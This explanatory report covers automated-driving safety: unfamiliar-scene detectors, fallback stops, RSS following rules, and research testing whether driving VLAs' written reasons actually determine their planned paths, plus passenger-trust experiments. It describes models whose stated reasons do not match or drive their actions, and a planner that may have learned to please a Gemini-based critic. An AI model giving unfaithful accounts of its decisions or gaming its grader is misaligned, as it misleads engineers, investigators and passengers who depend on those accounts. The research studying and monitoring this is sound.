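*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for software that adjusts a network's proposed path. Over 220 simulated routes, the software cut collisions from 117 to 97. On a set of 36 routes, the car had 10 collisions and completed 22 routes. Without the part of the software that favours progress along the route, it had 2 collisions but completed only 15.

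### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

A checker tests each proposal against known dangers. A company also needs to know when its car has entered conditions in which the software may be unreliable.

The test for the limits of the operational design domain is fairly direct. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides it into steps, using the example of automated trucks that drive between depots. The truck must measure a condition correctly, recognise that the value is outside the permitted range, and respond with a manoeuvre that reduces the risk. If the truck fails to detect heavy snow, nothing triggers the later steps.

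But a street within those limits can still contain something absent from the training data, such as a parade float. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs score how typical the current scene is of the training data, and engineers choose the threshold below which a scene counts as unfamiliar.

In *REDOUBT*, presented in 2025, Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested such a detector with four learned planners on recorded and simulated traffic. They treated the more common half of the scenario types, which made up 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar scenes, the detector also accepted 55% to 61% of unfamiliar ones, depending on the type of test. The other detectors they tried did worse.

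Suppose a car meets 1,000 scenes in those proportions, 950 familiar and 50 unfamiliar. At the worse of the two rates, the detector raises 48 false alarms, correctly flags 19 unfamiliar scenes and misses 31. If the car stopped at every alarm, most of its stops would be unnecessary, and it would still drive through most of the unfamiliar scenes.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a second check, which estimates whether the planned path is likely to cause a collision or leave the road. In a familiar scene, such as a left turn through dense traffic, it can catch a bad plan that a detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept. Together, the two checks flagged 90.5% of potentially unsafe cases. This figure doesn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything would score 100%. It also counts every unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe, even those where the car drove well.

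Given these error rates, a warning from such a detector is better used to slow the car, ask a remote assistant for help or save the scene for engineers than to stop the car in its lane. Wang and colleagues suggest both overriding unsafe decisions and saving difficult scenes for later training.

### How a car comes to stop

A fallback can start when the vehicle breaks down or leaves its operational design domain (ODD), when a checker finds no acceptable command, or when a detector identifies a scene as unfamiliar. According to *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025), either a safety driver then takes over or the vehicle manoeuvres to reach a minimal risk condition, often by slowing down in a controlled way.

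A car can reduce its functions gradually before its normal driving becomes unsafe, rather than going straight to a stop. For example, it might slow down when rain reaches one threshold and look for a parking bay at a higher one. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research on this gradual reduction and on how the timing and manner of a stop affect safety afterwards.

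Early warning gives the car more choice about where to stop. Braking from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 5 seconds and 50 m, which may leave the car in a traffic lane. If the nearest parking bay is 300 m away, the car needs at least 15 seconds' warning to reach it.

A stopping rule that suits one car may not suit a fleet. For example, many Waymo cars halted at once during the San Francisco power cut. Engineers could limit how many cars may stop on the same street, but then each car's behaviour would depend on cars that people nearby can't see.

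### Correct rules with wrong inputs

A proof about a rule doesn't cover the measurements the rule uses. In the example above, suppose the sensors measure the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 10 m/s. The software then calculates a safe gap of 40.4 m instead of the correct 59.1 m. It would apply the formula perfectly and record a consistent reason for its decision, but the car could still crash. Similarly, a rule against entering closed lanes would not have stopped the Waymo cars in Phoenix that failed to recognise the closure signs.

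Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a car should have at least two independent systems for detecting any object. If each system misses one object in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both miss only one object in a million. This is a good reason to combine cameras, lidar and radar, but their errors aren't always unrelated. If a tenth of each system's misses had a shared cause, such as heavy spray, both would miss about one object in 10,000, which is 100 times as many as with unrelated errors.

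Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that their guard acts only on the perception system's output. Its radar check helps because radar can detect a solid object without recognising what it is. The check wouldn't help on a flooded road, where there is no solid object to detect.

### Caution and the driver behind

Cautious rules can also obstruct traffic. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that an overly conservative monitor can make a car freeze, while an overly permissive one filters out little. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this problem by requiring RSS to be "useful", meaning it should allow agile driving, because overly defensive cars confuse human drivers and block the road. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues blame the way researchers score driving, and argue that a cautious stop and a collision should count as entirely different outcomes. That distinction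 is fair for a quiet street in a simulator, but stopping on a freeway can cause a collision.

Even a well-chosen rule can surprise the people nearby. If a car pulls in 25 m ahead of a robotaxi, with both travelling at 20 m/s, many human drivers in the robotaxi's place would ease off and let the gap grow. Under the following-distance rule with the example values, the robotaxi must brake at 4 m/s² after half a second. It brakes for about 0.7 seconds and slows by nearly 10 km/h before the gap is safe again. An engineer could predict this to a fraction of a second, but it could surprise the driver behind, who sees the robotaxi brake for a car that is pulling away from it.

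The gap that driver needs depends heavily on how hard the robotaxi brakes. Suppose the driver is also travelling at 20 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid hitting the robotaxi, the driver needs a gap of about 14 m if it brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², and about 38 m if it brakes at 8 m/s². Someone following 30 m behind would therefore crash if the robotaxi braked at the higher rate.

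RSS places responsibility for this crash on the driver behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also give a technical reason for not requiring the front car to respond to the car behind it. If it had to respond, it might need to speed up for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time. Leaving out this requirement avoids the contradiction and lets the software deal with each nearby vehicle separately.

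This settles who is at fault but doesn't prevent the crash. A developer could use the assumptions about following drivers in IEEE 2846 to limit how hard the robotaxi brakes when nothing ahead requires harder braking. In a rulebook, this limit would rank below avoiding a collision in front, so the robotaxi would still brake hard for a child but more gently for a false alarm about rain. The developer would have to decide how certain the software must be that there is a child before braking hard.

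## Getting explanations from driving software and testing whether they are true

A checker's rules explain why it overruled a neural network's path, but not why the network proposed that path. Engineers can investigate this in several ways, but each can produce an explanation that sounds right and doesn't match how the network chose the path.

### What each method needs, produces and misses

Suppose a car is following a van towards a crossing where a woman is waiting at the kerb, and the car's network applies the brakes. The network may have responded to the woman, the van's brake lights or something nobody has considered.

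| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | One image and the network's output | The image, with influential pixels coloured | It shows where the influence came from, but not what the network made of it |
| Smallest scene change | One scene and a different action | An altered scene that produces this action | The altered scene may be impossible on a real street |
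| Stand-in model | Many of the network's inputs and outputs | A short formula or set of rules that imitates the network | It may differ from the network in rare cases |
| Readable intermediate output | Sensor data | Detected objects, predicted movements or a sketch of the path | The planner may not rely on it |
| Written reason | Sensor data, sometimes with a route instruction | A sentence about the manoeuvre | The sentence may have no effect on the path |

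If a heat map highlights the woman, an engineer still doesn't know whether the network registered a pedestrian about to cross or just an upright shape near the kerb. The map can also be wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which classifies the mathematics behind such maps, describes a measure called infidelity. It compares the change that the map predicts with the change that occurs when somebody alters the input:

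infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

If the map attributes 2 m/s² of braking to the woman, but editing her out of the image reduces the braking by only 0.5 m/s², the error for that edit is (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25. The result depends on how the engineer edits the image. If the engineer covers the woman with a grey rectangle, the network may respond to the rectangle, which is itself an unfamiliar object.

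A map can highlight what a good driver would look at without showing what the software relied on. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), which reports experiments outside driving, found that training that made explanations more plausible did not consistently make them more faithful. One training method made a network more robust to misleading shortcuts but made its explanations less faithful.

Looking for the smallest scene change that alters the car's behaviour is more useful for prediction. If the car stops braking once the woman stands a metre further back, an engineer has found a boundary that may apply to other pedestrians. But a computer searching for the smallest change in pixels often finds a faint speckle that people wouldn't notice and that wouldn't occur on a real street. Several small changes may each stop the car from braking, such as moving the woman back or switching off the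 van's brake lights, and the search may report only one.

A stand-in model can be easy to read and still get the network's most important decisions wrong. If 100 of 10,000 decisions were emergency stops, a model that agreed with the network on 99% of the 10,000 could be wrong about every emergency stop.

Driving software can itself produce readable intermediate outputs. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 130 driving methods by the form of these outputs. Some produce text, and others produce images or maps of how the scene may develop. Text is easy to inspect but describes distances and movement poorly. Tang and colleagues point out that a trash bin and a stalled car are very different in language, even though a driver avoids them in the same way.

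Writing out reasoning takes time, which also puts pressure on developers to make these outputs less readable. In one comparison in the survey, a planner that wrote out its reasoning took 6.58 seconds. A version that used internal numerical states instead took 4.46 seconds and scored slightly higher.

### Braking because the brake light is on

A network can drive well on recorded data and still have learned the wrong cause, a problem called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to copy a human driver from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on instead of when it detects a pedestrian.

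The light is the easier cue, because a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. Suppose a typical stop lasts 5 seconds and the camera records ten images a second. A network that brakes whenever the light was on in the previous image gets 49 of the 50 images right. It gets only the first image wrong, when the driver noticed the pedestrian. When the network drives on the road, no human presses the pedal, so the light never comes on and the car never starts to brake.

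Giving the network more information can therefore make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues showed this in simulated control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the input. To address this, they trained a network that could work with different subsets of its inputs, then used trial runs or an expert's answers to find which subset to rely on.

Covering the dashboard solves the problem in the example, but driving networks commonly receive the car's own recent speed and steering, which contain much the same clue. An explanation such as "braking for a pedestrian" would not reveal the fault, because it would match the scene in nearly every recorded stop, where the human driver really was braking for a pedestrian.

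### Reasons written by people watching videos

Written driving explanations go back to BDD-X, a dataset that Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). Annotators watched nearly 7,000 dashcam videos and wrote what each driver did and why, for example that the car slowed because the light ahead was red. The researchers trained one network to predict the driving and another to write the explanations. They tried to make both attend to the same parts of the image, so that the explanations would reflect what the driving network based its predictions on.

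The dataset can't show whether the resulting text is faithful. The annotators were not the drivers, so even the human explanations are an onlooker's account of the driver's decision.

### How a VLA produces text and a path

A vision-language-action model (VLA) combines these tasks, producing text about the scene and then a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the chip company's model of that name in enough detail to follow a single decision:

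1. Several cameras record the road, and an encoder turns each image into about 160 tokens, the units that a language model processes. The car's recent motion becomes tokens too.
2. The language model uses them to write a short reason, such as that the car should nudge left because a trash bin is sticking into the lane.
3. A smaller network, the "action expert", starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of values. Each pair sets the car's acceleration and how tightly it turns for a tenth of a second, so together they define the next 6.4 seconds of driving.

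The action expert receives both the written reason and the language model's processed version of the images and recent motion, so it could produce a good path without using the reason.

AutoVLA, a research model, has no separate action expert. The same network writes its reasoning and then chooses a series of short movements from a list, and these join up to form the path. It can still use the images while choosing, so it too can pick a path without relying on the reasoning it wrote.

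Alpamayo-R1 learned to write reasons from a dataset built to avoid some weaknesses of earlier ones. Labellers first watch two seconds of video and note anything that might affect the driving. They then see the next six seconds, choose the driver's decision from a fixed list and write a reason using only what they noted. This stops them from citing something that had not happened yet. People labelled only about a tenth of the data, and AI models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. The reasons are more disciplined than free-form ones, but they still come from observers rather than the driver.

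According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. In closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what happens next, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA also used the model to drive a car on city streets.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves the driving, whether or not it is faithful. NVIDIA's results are evidence that the reasoning is functional in this sense. Practice at writing reasons could improve driving by teaching the network to notice useful things, even if the action expert later does not use those reasons.

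### Editing the reasons and measuring the path

If a model's written reasoning helps determine its path, changing the meaning of that reasoning should change the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four VLAs in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reasoning, replaced the text with an edited version, and had the model produce a path from the same images, motion history and random seed.

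Any change of wording might shift the path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also tested a harmless paraphrase and subtracted its effect:

Δ_T(s) = D(a_T(s), a_self(s)) − D(a_paraphrase(s), a_self(s))

Here *s* is the scene and *T* is the edit. a_self is the path from the model's own text, a_T is the path from the edited text, and a_paraphrase is the path from the paraphrase. *D* is the distance between two paths, averaged over all their points. If reversing a decision moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, then Δ is 0.6 m.

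Manalu and colleagues edited the text in five ways. They deleted it, replaced it with meaningless dots of the same length, or inserted a decision from another scene. They also had a language model rewrite the decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and used a fixed template to negate it. For comparison, they measured how far each path moved when they blanked the cameras.

AutoVLA and ORION, another research model, drove 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset. AutoVLA and two versions of Alpamayo drove 349 scenes from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. Each percentage below is the average Δ as a share of the movement that blanking the cameras caused.

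| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Dots | Another scene's decision | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Movement with cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
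| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on the presence of normal text than on its meaning. Replacing AutoVLA's reasoning with dots moved its path further than reversing the decision did. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to the meaning of its written reasons. Changing their content moved its path 14 to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, but deleting them moved it no further than paraphrasing them did. The model apparently didn't need its reasons to find the path, although a contradictory reason could divert it. Manalu and colleagues describe Alpamayo-R1, which shares the same design, as trained only by imitation, although NVIDIA's paper also describes reward-based training. If the R1 version they tested was trained only by imitation, the extra training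 in Alpamayo-1.5 may have strengthened the link between reasons and path.

It's hard to judge whether 19% is high or low, because how far a path should move depends on the manoeuvre. Suppose a car nudges half a metre left for a third of its path. Reversing the nudge moves those points by 1 m and the whole path by 0.33 m on average, which is about 10% of Alpamayo-1.5's camera figure. A model that followed its text perfectly could therefore score only about 10% on such scenes.

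Reversing a stop should have a much bigger effect. A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² stops in about 17 m, whereas one that keeps going covers 64 m in 6.4 seconds. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path by only 2.1 m on average, which would be far too little if many of the edits reversed a stop. The results aren't broken down by manoeuvre, so readers can't tell how far small manoeuvres account for the low average.

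The edited text also contradicted the images, and a car should probably not accelerate towards a pedestrian because of one wrong sentence. Ignoring the text in such a conflict may be the safe choice, but it still means that the text did not determine the path.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the scene instead of the text. They used image-editing software to remove an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new text never described the removed object as still there, which is good evidence that the models' reasons depend on the camera images. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge right to a nudge left while its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occurred.

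In their October 2026 preprint, they compared planned paths on recorded scenes, so they didn't test whether any mismatch would have worsened closed-loop driving.

### Whether a path's endpoint is a fair test of a nudge

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited text matched the models' own paths. They selected scenes where the text described a move to the left or right, then looked at which side the path ended on.

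| Model and dataset | Paths ending on the stated side | Gap between median "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | Not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

At face value, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation predicts whether its endpoint will be to the left or right of its starting point no better than a coin toss would. Checking the explanation against the endpoint is a fair test for a turn at a junction but a poor one for a nudge, which NVIDIA defines as a temporary move. A car that swerves left around a trash bin and returns to the middle of its lane within 6.4 seconds has done what its explanation said, but its endpoint may be on either side of where it started.

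Bends in the road cause a bigger problem. A car following a gentle curve moves sideways by roughly the square of the distance it travels, divided by twice the radius of the curve. At 15 m/s it covers 96 m in 6.4 seconds, so on a curve with a radius of 1 km it ends about 96² / 2,000 ≈ 4.6 m to one side, which would hide a half-metre nudge. Foutter and colleagues warn the AI model that labels their data not to treat a large sideways offset on its own as evidence of a manoeuvre.

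*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives a real example from Alpamayo-1.5 in which the endpoint test would have wrongly found a contradiction between the model's text and its path. The text called for a nudge left around a trash bin, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. Because the lane curved right, the path still ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading.

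Yu and colleagues had people compare text and path using video, maps and measurements. They examined 150 pairs from Alpamayo-1.5 and first rejected 50 whose text was unreliable, usually because it mentioned something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the remaining 100 paths, 74 matched their text. This suggests that the endpoint test greatly exaggerates the mismatch, although the result isn't a direct correction to the 46% figure because it includes manoeuvres such as following another vehicle and excludes the unreliable text.

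AutoVLA's high score also needs careful interpretation. The 7 m gap between its endpoints suggests that many of its statements concerned turns, for which the test works well. But AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left can lead to both text about turning left and a path that turns left, without either affecting the other. The editing experiment supports this explanation, because changing the content of AutoVLA's text had little effect on its path.

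### Conflicting results for the same model

Other researchers disagree about whether Alpamayo-1.5's text affects its path. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that the text had a causal effect, even though it often didn't match the actions. It also found that ORION's text matched its actions well but did not influence them. Both results broadly agree with the editing experiments by Manalu and colleagues.

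*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the text had no measurable effect on Alpamayo-1.5's path. When researchers inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the model's text for the same scene, the paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either its images or its motion history. They concluded that current driving vision-language-action models (VLAs) produce text alongside the path but don't use the text to plan.

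The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. In both *CausalDriveBench* and the experiments by Manalu and colleagues, removing Alpamayo-1.5's text barely changed the path. The results differ when researchers insert a contradictory reason. Differences in scenes, wording or the way researchers insert the text could explain this, and running both procedures on the same scenes would test that. Until then, it's reasonable to say that the text can influence the path under some conditions, but not that it is the reason for the path.

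*Lost in Fog* (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 clips, disturbing the sensor data in eight ways and recording whether the model's explanation changed. The path moved 21.8 m on average when the explanation changed, compared with 4.1 m when it stayed the same. This association doesn't show that either depends on the other, because heavy interference with the cameras could have disrupted the text and the path separately. A changed explanation may still be a useful warning that something is wrong. These three papers are also preprints.

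### Why consistency is necessary but not enough

Foutter and colleagues tried to make reasoning more faithful through training. They first used 200 driving samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reward-based training. An annotator judged whether the explanation had changed and whether each version fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which path was closer to the human driver's.

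The path's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the explanation also improved. But the trained model often produced a better path when its explanation was unchanged or worse, so a better path isn't good evidence of a better explanation.

The researchers then described a fully faithful planner. It would use the image to describe the scene, the description to write a justification, the justification to make a decision, and the decision to plan the path. Each step would depend only on the one before it, so nothing could affect the path except through the text. Every step should also be consistent with the earlier ones. If the text says "turn left" and the path turns right, the explanation can't be faithful in this sense.

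An explanation that is consistent with the car's path isn't necessarily true. Suppose a planner always writes that it is stopping for the red light, but actually stops because the car ahead has its brake lights on. At most red lights, the image, the text and the path all agree. The fault appears only when the car is first in the queue. To find out what affected the planner's decision, an engineer would need to change the text, the traffic light or the car ahead.

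A written reason is faithful only if its content influences the path and the path matches what the words ordinarily mean. A planner that turned right whenever its text said "left" would meet the first condition, since its path would depend completely on the text, but the text would still mislead readers.

To train for consistency, Foutter and colleagues built a "critic", a smaller AI model that judges five links between the image, the text and the path. They trained it on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. They then trained a new planner, rewarding it for accurate paths and for passing the critic's checks. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on American scenes.

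| Training | Average path error | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Plus reward for an accurate path | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Plus reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Plus rewards for an accurate path and passing the critic | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, the critic raised consistency by 18 percentage points but increased the path error by about 4%. Compared with matching expert reasoning, it raised consistency by only 4 points. The critic-trained planner was better at making its path fit its justification (71% against 65%), but worse at describing the scene correctly (69% against 77%).

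Gemini also scored the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect the planner learning to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. Even with the critic, nearly four in ten outputs contained an inconsistency.

The researchers also used AI to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The critic-trained planner gave an appropriate reason and a matching path in 7.6% of them, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it means about five successes instead of three. Both results are poor, and the difference could easily be chance.

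Like the work by Manalu and colleagues, this is a preprint based on planned paths. Foutter and colleagues call testing the planner in a closed-loop simulator an important next step. They also accept that their method measures consistency and can't rule out that the images influence the path in a hidden way.

### Designing software that needs no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should build models people can understand directly, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She reasoned that an explanation produced afterwards can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, its user can't tell which cases those are.

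Rudin also disputed the common belief that understandable models must be less accurate. Her strongest examples involve data that already has meaningful categories, such as a person's age and criminal record. Driving software starts with millions of pixels, which makes an understandable model much harder to build. She pointed to image-recognition networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, but recognising a bird is simpler than driving through a junction.

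The nuclear store's rover and the driving rulebooks come closer to her ideal, because people can read the beliefs and rules that determine the action. A developer could apply the same principle to a VLA by giving the planner only the readable output, with no access to the images, so that its plan would have to depend on the text.

However, the planner would lose any information the text left out. "Nudge left for the trash bin" omits how far to move and how close the oncoming car is. A list of objects with positions and speeds would be much better, although it might leave out the pedestrian's phone or the way she is leaning. A developer therefore has to choose between a planner that can use information nobody can read and one that must drive without it. No experiment described here measures how much driving without that information would reduce safety.

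The best reply to Rudin is that engineers can use an explanation without believing it. In the brake-light example, a heat map that highlights the dashboard gives an engineer a reason to cover the light and repeat the test. If the car stops braking, the engineer has found the fault, whether or not the map was accurate in general.

Yu and colleagues offer some evidence for this. Among their 100 pairs with reliable text, 7 of the 26 paths that contradicted the text were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched it. They then built an automatic monitor that gives an AI model the text, the path and the path's position relative to the lane. The best version flagged 25 paths, including 7 of the 9 unsafe ones, whereas 25 paths picked at random would include about two.

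That would be very useful to an engineer deciding which recordings to review. It would be less useful in a moving car, because 18 of the 25 alarms were false and Alpamayo plans ten times a second. The sample of unsafe paths is also small, and people had removed the unreliable text beforehand, which wouldn't be possible on the road. The study, another preprint, took its examples from closed-loop simulation but didn't test whether acting on the alarms would prevent crashes.

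Rudin's objection is much stronger when the person receiving the explanation can't check it. An engineer can remove the woman at the crossing from the scene, rerun it, and see whether the car still brakes. A crash investigator could do the same only if the company had kept the sensor data and the exact version of the software, and a passenger can only read the explanation on the screen.

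## What passengers and people on the street can understand and trust

Most people who encounter a robotaxi have to decide how far to trust it from what they have seen, heard and read, because they will never rerun a scene to check an explanation. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that somebody or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behavior. For example, a passenger who barely trusts a robotaxi may still take it because the last bus has gone.

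Lee and See also observe that trust tends to matter less in stable, well-structured settings, such as a closed site with trained staff. It matters more where a machine is too complicated to understand fully and no procedure covers what happens next, as on a city street.

### Trust that fits the situation

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system can do. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust is the opposite error, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

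Suppose an automated driving system completes 99% of ordinary trips without a serious mistake, but only 80% of trips through roadworks. A user who expects 99% everywhere is right about ordinary trips but overtrusts the system in roadworks, where trips with a serious mistake are 20 times as common as she expects.

Experience corrects this error slowly. If 2% of her trips pass through roadworks, the system handles 98.6% of all her trips, so its overall record is very close to what she expected. With 500 trips a year, she meets roadworks about ten times. The chance that the system gets through the first three without a mistake is 0.8³, or 51%, so after several months she may well have no reason to change her mind.

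Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, because it doesn't vary with the function or the situation. Trust can also lack resolution. If she expected 97% in roadworks, she would have noticed that they are harder, but her trust would have fallen by only 2 points when the system's ability fell by 19.

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that people use to decide whether to trust a machine: how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A robotaxi passenger learns about performance from her own rides, which is how the user above misjudges the car. If she knew that the software recognises cars more reliably than cones, she could lower her expectations before it made its first mistake. This is the strongest argument for giving ordinary users explanations.

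Public opinion surveys, such as the American Automobile Association's, usually measure a general attitude toward automated vehicles. Much of that attitude forms before people have ridden in one. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025) reviews studies in which people who already knew about automated vehicles were more optimistic about using them. Other studies in the review link distrust to news about crashes, and unrealistic expectations to marketing that promises too much.

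### Who can act on an explanation

At 30 m/s on a freeway, a warning 150 m before a closed lane gives a driver supervising a Level 2 car five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel. If she trusts the system too much, she may not be ready to react in that time. Kraus (2019) points out in *The more you know* that distrust can also be harmful, because a distrustful driver may keep control when the automation would drive more safely.

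A robotaxi passenger can mostly just accept what happens, complain or ask the car to stop, and on a freeway stopping may be the most dangerous choice. When a Waymo sped into freeway roadworks, its passenger could not have steered out of them even if the car had explained what it was doing. A message could still reassure or warn a passenger after a sudden halt, and after the ride she can decide not to take another.

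Tekkesinoglu and colleagues argue that when people feel they have no control, how safe they feel depends largely on their trust in the system. Their actual safety still depends on the car, so experiments with passengers tend to measure feelings, while experiments with drivers can also measure whether an explanation changes how they drive.

### Telling a driver what the car is doing, or why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, did both. They put 64 university students, aged 18 to 27, in a driving simulator at Stanford University built from half a Ford Mustang. The students drove a 12 km course themselves, but the car braked automatically when a hazard appeared, such as debris or a jaywalker. Each student drove with one of four kinds of advance voice message, which works out at 16 students for each:

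- the action alone ("Car is braking")
- the reason alone ("Obstacle ahead")
- both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead")
- no message

Students who heard a reason for the car's action, with or without a description of the action, rated the car more highly on a scale combining "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable". Koo and colleagues report that the students felt best when they heard the reason alone and worst when they heard both. This second result deserves less weight because the published scores for these feelings run opposite to the paper's description of the scale.

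The students who heard both the action and the reason drove most safely, although drivers reportedly liked that message least. They ran over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only the action. Hearing only the reason, which drivers reportedly liked best, made no difference compared with hearing no message.

Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave all the driving to the car, including the steering, which was still their job. This is plausible, but they didn't test what the drivers thought their job was. They also compared five other measures, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and found no significant differences. If all six measures were independent, chance would produce at least one result as strong as the one they found about 6% of the time. The experiment, which the carmaker Nissan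 supported, measured attitudes and driving but not whether anyone understood the car better.

### Explaining before or after the car acts

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the same messages help people who aren't driving. The 32 participants, whose average age was 27, rode in a simulated Level 4 car at the University of Michigan and never had to take over. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive.

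On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, a voice explained each action seven seconds before it happened, for example "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." On a third, the voice explained each action within a second afterward. On the fourth, it gave the reason in advance and asked for permission to act.

People gave the highest trust ratings when the car explained an action before taking it. Explanations after the action did not raise trust, and when the researchers averaged the two timings, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Asking for permission didn't raise the trust ratings either, although people ranked that drive fairly high among the four drives. They also rated the car that asked for permission as less intelligent than the one that explained itself in advance.

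Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives. Du and colleagues contrast this with an experiment Koo and others published in 2016, in which advance explanations reduced anxiety. People in that experiment were still driving, so unexplained braking interfered with what they were doing. The difference in results fits the distinction between drivers and passengers, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

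Each kind of drive had different events. The drive with advance explanations included an oversized vehicle blocking the road, while the drive with later explanations included a truck that stopped abruptly. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from the events rather than the timing of the explanations.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 97 m in seven seconds, so the software would have to determine its next action that far ahead. This is often possible for a planned detour or a lorry blocking the lane, but not when a child runs out between parked cars, which is when a passenger is most likely to want an explanation. Any explanation of such a hard stop has to come afterwards. Du and colleagues cite one experiment, by Körber and others, in which giving people the reason for a take-over request after the event did not significantly raise trust but did make them feel that they understood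 the system better.

Du and colleagues measured only attitudes. They asked people in a trust questionnaire how predictable the car was, but didn't check whether anybody could predict what it would do.

### When the explanation is wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024, presented at a conference in 2025), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues examined what happens when a car drives well but explains its driving badly. They showed 232 people in the United States short videos of simulated drives. Participants were 24 years old on average, and about three-quarters were women. Each person saw nine scenes three times. The driving in a scene was the same each time, but the explanation, which was both spoken and written on the dashboard, changed.

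In a scene where the car slowed for a pedestrian, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The worst got both wrong: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

| Rating | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
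| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

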